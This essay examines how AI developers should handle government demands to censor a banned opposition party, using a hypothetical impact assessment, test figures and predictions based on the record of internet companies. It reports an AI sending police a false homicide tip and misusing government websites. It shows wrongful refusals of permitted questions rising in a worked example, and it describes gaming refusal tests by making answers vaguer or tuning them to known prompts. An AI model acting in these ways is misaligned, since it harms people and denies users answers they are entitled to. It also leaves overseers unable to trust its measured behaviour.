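The condition clearly fails the third part, necessity and proportionality. Even if the party had organised violence, the regulator could have banned help with attacks or recruitment and still allowed factual answers. The condition restricts answers about a peaceful party more than OpenAI's own rules restrict answers about the Islamic State, a terrorist organisation. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model may not write recruitment material for the group but may explain what it is and what it has done.

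If the Harvest Party had an armed wing, a ban on helping it recruit or raise money could pass the test, and the developer would have good reason to refuse requests for that help everywhere.

### Four possible responses

| Response | Users in the country | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Silent refusal everywhere | No answer and no explanation | No answer and no explanation |
| Silent refusal in the country | No answer and no explanation | Normal answers |
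| Refusal in the country with notice | No answer, but users know that the law is the reason | Normal answers |
| No launch | No service | Normal answers |

**Silent refusal everywhere** is the easiest option to reject. It lets one country's regulator control which questions people in every other country can get answered, and that can't be justified as respect for local law. A developer could still do this by accident if it trained the refusal into its main model to avoid paying for a separate filter.

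**Silent refusal in the country** limits the damage but misleads users, who may conclude that the model has no information about the party or that the party doesn't matter. Refusing silently would also break OpenAI's October 2025 rule on legally required omissions.

**Refusal with notice** is more honest, but users can look elsewhere only if the government hasn't blocked the alternatives. The developer is still enforcing the same disproportionate condition. The regulator may also forbid the notice, because a message about a banned party reminds people that the party exists.

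**No launch** keeps the developer from taking part in the censorship, but it also denies 4 million people help with medicine, schoolwork and other subjects the regulator permits. They will probably use a domestic model instead, which may censor more and share its records with the police.

The choice between the last two is closer than it looks. Either way, users get no answers from this model about the Harvest Party. Launching gives them answers on other subjects and a notice about the missing one. But it also exposes them to the risk that the police obtain records, and it gives the regulator some respectability and the leverage to make the company lengthen the list of banned subjects.

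The developer should first ask for a narrower condition, because it has no local users or revenue to lose yet. If the regulator insists on a full ban, launching with notice is defensible only if the regulator permits the notice and lets the model explain to former members what the law now says about them. The October 2025 Model Spec preserves "safety-critical information" even where local law restricts other answers, and information about a person's risk of arrest ought to qualify. The developer must also be able to keep the filter outside the model's weights and keep the records out of the police's reach. If any of these requirements is not met, the developer should not enter the market.

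The company should also write down beforehand what would make it leave, such as a demand for users' names or a second banned party. The rule would be harder to agree on once the service was making money.

### What the developer would track

Suppose the regulator accepts the notice and the exception for former members, and the developer launches. It needs to know whether the filter does what the two sides agreed and nothing more. It could write 700 test prompts and run them every month, in the local language, from inside and outside the country. These are the numbers of prompts refused:

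| Test prompts | Total | In the country, month 1 | In the country, month 6 | Abroad, month 1 | Abroad, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the Harvest Party | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2 | 18 |
| The same questions about a legal party | 200 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Former members' questions about the law | 100 | 5 | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| Farming questions that mention a harvest | 100 | 3 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
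| Requests to threaten or locate party members | 100 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 97 |

The model should refuse the first group only inside the country and the last group everywhere. It should answer the 400 prompts in the other three groups. In the country, it wrongly refused 12 of them (3 percent) in the first month and 84 (21 percent) in the sixth. Somebody may have broadened the filter, perhaps after a complaint from the regulator. The extra refusals made nobody safer, since the model handled the dangerous requests about as well as before.

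Abroad, where the licence has no force, refusals of factual questions about the party rose from 1 percent to 9 percent. A filter limited to one country shouldn't cause this, so engineers would check whether a newer version of the model had learned to refuse from conversations recorded in that country.

The questions about a legal party are there for comparison. The October 2025 Model Spec bars political persuasion aimed at a particular demographic group, whichever party it supports. If the model declines to write a Harvest Party advertisement aimed at young women, it may be following that rule. Making the same request for a legal party would help show whether it is.

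Testers would also have to read the answers. A bland paragraph that avoids the question should count as a refusal, or the developer could improve its figures by making the model vaguer. Testers should also check whether each refusal carries a notice. If 196 of the 200 refusals about the party carried one in the first month and only 150 did in the sixth, the share of silent refusals would have risen from 2% to 25%.

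Developers already have some of the tools for this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. But such tests can't show that a rule itself is bad. If the developer wrote the regulator's ban into its specification, a model that never mentioned the Harvest Party would score perfectly. The test set therefore needs cases involving farmers and former members, chosen because the assessment found that they could be harmed.

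Prompts also can't measure what happens to people, so the developer should count requests for user records and official demands to ban new subjects, and give local groups a safe way to report arrests. It should then publish the condition, the test results and the number of users who saw a notice. If the police identified someone through its records, it would owe that person help, such as legal costs and support for the family, as Yahoo eventually provided.

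### Is human rights law a suitable standard?

Human rights treaties bind states, but the test still applies in the worked case because a state is imposing the restriction and the developer is using the test to judge that state's demand. This answers the objection that a private developer has no more duty to discuss the Harvest Party than a newspaper has to print a letter. The UN Guiding Principles also give companies a responsibility of their own, though it is not legally binding.

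The objection has more force when a developer refuses political requests on its own initiative. The first part of the test doesn't apply literally, because a company doesn't make laws. The nearest equivalent is a precise rule that users can read in advance, which a good specification provides. The developer can still ask whether the rule serves a legitimate purpose and whether a narrower rule would be enough. OpenAI includes human rights in its red lines, so critics can hold it to its own commitment.

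Anthropic's critics want it to do the same. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues recommended that Anthropic's constitution cite the Guiding Principles and other human rights law. They were writing for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on online safety. The second post in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, argued that these citations would anchor ethical terms that Anthropic leaves undefined.

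Developers can use human rights law to work out what a model's answer should take into account, though others may doubt that it is any more definite, since it protects both expression and privacy. A historian's request for the names of everyone at the Harvest Party's founding congress involves both, and the law doesn't determine the answer. Under it, the developer would still consider whether the names are already public and whether people on the list could be arrested. The law also rules out some easy answers, including a ban on the whole subject.

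Examples have to provide the rest of the guidance, and specifications already contain many. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version of OpenAI's specification have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An impact assessment could supply better ones. The historian's request would be a good first example, because reasonable people would disagree about how to answer it and the developer would have to explain its choice.

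The practical objection is that models change too fast to assess. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again ten weeks later. Foley Hoag's assessment of Facebook in India took more than two years to produce a four-page summary. An assessment that slow would describe a model no longer in use.

But due diligence is supposed to be continuous. ECNL draws the same conclusion about AI agents, whose risks change as they accumulate memory and gain access to new tools. The country's laws and the people at risk change slowly, so the developer could review its assessment of both once a year, or sooner if an election, a new law or a new feature such as memory changed the risks. It could run the 700 prompts automatically before every release and delay the release if the number of wrong refusals exceeded a limit set in advance.

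The prompts would also need to change regularly, because engineers who see the same 700 questions every month will eventually fix the model's answers to those questions, whether or not its other answers improve. No list will contain every innocent question that a filter might catch. The developer would probably first learn of a missing one from a user's complaint, so it needs someone in its complaints department who speaks the user's language.

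## What does the record predict for AI companies?

No law requires developers to take as much care as the Harvest Party example calls for, and most of the people who would benefit from that care will never be important customers. The record of internet and phone companies gives some idea of how much care developers will take anyway. Six predictions follow from it, each with an observation that would refute it. They are based on a few dozen companies at most, so they describe tendencies, and a single exception would not refute most of them.

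### Policies and staff will come first

A company can write a policy or hire a human rights director without anyone's permission, and investors can easily check that it has. Refusing a government's demand costs money or endangers staff, and the company gets no credit for a refusal that stays secret. So AI developers will probably publish commitments and hire human rights staff well before they change how they respond to government demands.

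The evidence for the early policies is strong. Assessors for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) mostly recommended organisational changes, and companies made many of them. AI seems to be going the same way. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, 38 percent of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI and none discloses the results of its human rights impact assessments. The "none" may be too strong, since GNI points readers to AI-related assessments by Microsoft, Intel and Google. The Alliance also runs a coalition of investors and civil society groups that presses companies on AI. According to its *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025), companies published new principles during the coalition's first phase, and the second phase began in 2024 on the premise that principles were not enough.

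It is harder to show that decisions lag behind, because outsiders can't tell a secret refusal from no refusal. The prediction would fail if developers refused demands in documented cases before they had a policy or anyone responsible for it. It would also fail if most developers that adopted a policy could name a launch or feature that the policy had changed within a year.

### Due diligence will matter most before launch

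As in the Harvest Party example, a developer can refuse most easily before it launches in a country. AI developers also have a technical reason to act early. The Global Network Initiative warns that retraining a model is difficult, so governments' limits on it may do harm that is hard to remedy later. Stored conversations create a similar problem, because once a product relies on them, deleting them makes it worse. Abdalla reports that keeping them can improve a model's accuracy, personalisation and safety while reducing privacy.

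The evidence moderately supports this prediction. Yahoo's choice of servers for Vietnam and Google's decision to keep email out of China both came early, but nobody has tied either to a formal assessment. Early advice can also fail, as it did when Google signed the Nimbus contract. The version of ChatGPT planned for the Emirates will be an early test. The prediction is wrong if OpenAI and other developers loosen political limits mostly after launch, because of assessments they made while the service was running.

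### Developers will give way where a state has a hold on them

The best evidence comes from Russia, where Google resisted more once most of its staff had left. Apple's concessions in China support the same conclusion, but only five or six companies can be compared there.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China or Russia, so their hard cases will come from other countries. Gulf states can offer capital and data centres, and India can threaten compliance staff with prison. The American government has power over more of their employees than any other government does, yet Anthropic kept its limits on the US Department of Defense's use of Claude. *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026. Google's staff in Moscow could hardly have done the same. The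 prediction should therefore apply mainly where courts would not protect a company's employees from the state.

The prediction would be wrong if several developers with offices and substantial revenue in countries with repressive governments kept refusing political demands for a year after officials threatened their staff or service.

### Expensive advice will need outside pressure

An executive who turns down a contract has to explain the lost revenue, while the people protected by the refusal often pay the company nothing. Reporters, employees and investors can change this incentive by making it damaging to accept the contract, too.

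This prediction has the weakest support of the six. It relies on two failed recommendations about Nimbus, the accounts of anonymous consultants, and Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli unit after a newspaper exposé. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense counts somewhat against the prediction, since the company accepted serious consequences, though not because of any known impact assessment.

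AI companies' employees are used to organising. Pielemeier (2026) reports in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* that 1,386 of them signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help slow frontier development. Employees may be less willing to fight over a censored chatbot in a distant country, and they first have to learn that it exists. Outside groups may also be less able to help. According to Anjum, Vicky Bowman, who chairs the GNI's board, said that drastic budget cuts had hit civil society and academia in 2025.

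To refute the prediction, two or three developers would have to publish assessments that recommended something clearly expensive, such as declining a contract, and show that they had followed the recommendation before any leak, protest or shareholder vote.

### Members will look better, whatever membership does

Joining a voluntary body requires little change from a company that already does most of what the body asks. In November 2025, AppLogic Networks, formerly Sandvine, began a year as an observer at the Global Network Initiative (GNI). By then it had made what Jason Pielemeier, the GNI's executive director, called an "impressive range of commitments" on human rights (*GNI Welcomes New Observer Member*, 2025). If AppLogic behaves well from now on, the GNI will be only partly responsible.

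The AI developers in the GNI are mainly Google, Microsoft and Meta, which joined as internet companies. Anjum names neither OpenAI nor Anthropic among the companies assessed in 2025 or due for assessment in 2026. Google, Meta and Cloudflare belonged to the working group behind the GNI's AI brief, but the GNI lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a member of that group. Comparing GNI members with other developers would therefore mostly compare older, very large companies with younger ones.

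Researchers could do better by testing models before and after a developer joins, and comparing the results with those of a similar developer that does not join. In an invented example, researchers ask both developers' models the same lawful political questions a year before and a year after. The member's refusal rate falls ten points, from 30 to 20 percent, and the other developer's falls eight, from 32 to 24 percent. Because the other developer improved by eight points without joining, the best estimate of what membership achieved is two points. If new members generally started out no better than other developers and became better only after joining, the prediction would be wrong.

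### Early audits will check procedures, and hardly anyone will fail

A voluntary audit needs the company's cooperation, which gives the company a say in the standard. Auditors also find it much easier to establish that a company followed its own process than to decide whether it should have refused a government. All 19 determinations in three of the GNI's cycles were favourable, and some developers' proposals suggest that AI audits will start the same way.

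Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compare the positions of five companies:

| Company | Position on outside checks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | Independent audits as a requirement of every state law |
| Google | Annual audits by established firms, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
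| Microsoft (in 2023) | Outside testing as part of a licensing scheme |
| Meta | No mention of external audits |

Anthropic's proposal is the most promising, because random assignment helped make auditors in Gujarat more truthful. But as Pielemeier and colleagues summarise them, none of these positions includes an audit of how a developer responds to governments that want its model censored.

An annex to the Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s AI brief comes closest to such a proposal. It applies the GNI Principles to AI companies and their suppliers of data, hardware and software. GNI wants companies to keep records of government interventions, put their boards in charge of the risks, and tell users about individual restrictions where the law allows. It also calls for "inclusion of AI services in GNI assessments where relevant". An outside assessor would then examine government demands about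 models, but only at companies that join GNI, and those companies could easily dispute which services are "relevant".

An open letter of October 2026 calls more broadly for human rights oversight of AI. It comes from a project that the GNI runs with the National Law University Delhi, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*. The letter favours assessment methods that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop together. Pielemeier compared it with three other letters from 2026 that also called for independent oversight of AI, and found that relatively few people had signed more than one. A practical guide to human rights due diligence is due in early 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*.

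Governments may be the right bodies to test models for catastrophic risks, but they are badly placed to audit resistance to government pressure. An agency that can block a model's release, as Anthropic proposes, would itself have leverage over the developer. A body like the GNI is a better auditor, provided it assigns the assessors itself.

One published finding that a named developer had mishandled a specific government demand would seriously weaken this prediction, and a second would probably refute it.

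### How far are AI models like platforms?

An AI developer can give in to government pressure less visibly than a platform can. GreatFire can notice when Apple removes a VPN app from its store, but a model's refusal leaves no missing item to notice, because the answer never existed. A transparency report that counts removed items would therefore leave out these refusals.

A single specification can also govern a model in every country, so a concession to one government may affect users everywhere. A developer might sometimes be able to resist a regulator's demand by saying it has no local version to alter. It can no longer say this once it has built a localised model for someone else, and the regulator may already know that adding a filter takes little work.

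If a developer releases a model's weights, it has to do nearly all its due diligence before the release, because it can't control the copies afterward. A government that can retrain the model also has less need to threaten the developer, so the record of such threats is a poorer guide. In one respect, releasing a model is less dangerous to users than Telenor's sale of its network, because the weights don't come with a log of who asked what.

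In other ways, AI developers are easier to check. Meta would not publish the internal guidance its moderators use, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. Outsiders can dispute the wording of published rules. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* criticises Google's ban on content that "promotes or encourages hatred" as too broad and vague.

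A bigger advantage is that AI models can be tested on a large scale. Suppose a model's rate of wrong refusals appears to rise from 3 percent to 6 percent between two releases. Chance alone could easily produce that difference if testers asked 100 questions each time, but it almost never would if they asked 2,000 separate questions. Software can put 2,000 questions to a model in many languages at little cost, which nobody could do with a platform's moderators. Outsiders should therefore be able to tell that a new policy has changed nothing much sooner than they could with platforms.

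Outsiders may be unable to test a chatbot built for a government's own use, and a test from abroad can miss a local filter. Testing also can't show what a company gives the police. On user data, AI companies are almost fully comparable to platforms, because a stored conversation can lead to someone's imprisonment just as an email can.

### The hopeful and the sceptical reading

The GNI's own account is optimistic. Anjum describes how Google fitted the EU Digital Services Act's requirements into risk procedures that the GNI Principles had already influenced. Wikimedia based its first risk assessment under the Act partly on a human rights assessment from 2020. Brookings is similarly optimistic about the voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers that the G7 launched in February 2025, because it lets companies learn from one another's practices.

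The strongest hopeful argument is that a developer with trained staff, few stored records and an agreed limit on its cooperation will respond better to an official's demand than one that starts thinking about the problem that day. Its procedures can later become the basis for complying with a law, and public testing can expose companies that only pretend to prepare.

Sceptics doubt that companies will police themselves at all. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) complains that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls a bill that Anthropic was promoting a "bad joke". The bill would let the government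 block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A chatbot that hid an opposition party from 4 million voters would fall far below that threshold.

Görgen's and Merchant's objection applies to human rights due diligence, though neither is writing about it. The strongest form of the objection is that due diligence can make matters worse, because a favourable finding from a respected body reassures people who might otherwise demand a law. The GNI's board approved Facebook after the slowdown in Vietnam and Telenor after the coup in Myanmar.

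The sceptics are right about current audits but have less to offer on what would replace them, since existing laws cover few such decisions and Apple, which was outside the GNI, did no better in China. The hopeful reading is most convincing about choices a company makes before launch, when it can still protect people without defying anyone.

Voluntary arrangements can also become mandatory quickly. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent police in Philadelphia a false homicide tip and misused government websites. The White House then declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional", only weeks after it had endorsed a voluntary system. But the American government was reacting to problems on its own territory, and dissidents abroad can't count on it to react as fast on their behalf.

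### What is worth carrying over

In the cases where companies protected users best, the protection came from where they kept data and which employees the police could reach. An AI developer should therefore put most of its effort into deciding which countries to enter and when to leave them, what data to store, whom to employ in each country, and whether local restrictions can be kept out of the model's weights.

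Developers should log every government demand from the start, including phone calls and complaints that governments file under the developer's own rules. A young company can do this easily and avoid the trouble Meta had when it tried to count such complaints years later.

When Meta responded to BSR's 21 recommendations, readers could see which ones it refused. AI developers should do the same, and should also publish test results from before and after each change, which Meta's reports lacked.

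The people who test models for safety should help decide how an AI company responds to governments, as the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* recommends. They are likely to know whether engineers can restrict a model in only one country and what else the restriction would block, while human rights staff are more likely to know whom the police arrest. The initiative's *Event Resources* (2026) calls the two communities "too often siloed" and describes a forum held in November to bring them together.

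Other parts of the platforms' practice are less useful. A user in Abu Dhabi cannot learn which answers a model withholds from a finding that its developer acted in good faith and improved over time. A compliance rate, the share of government demands a company obeys, is only slightly more informative, because a single demand to a developer can cover every question about a political party.
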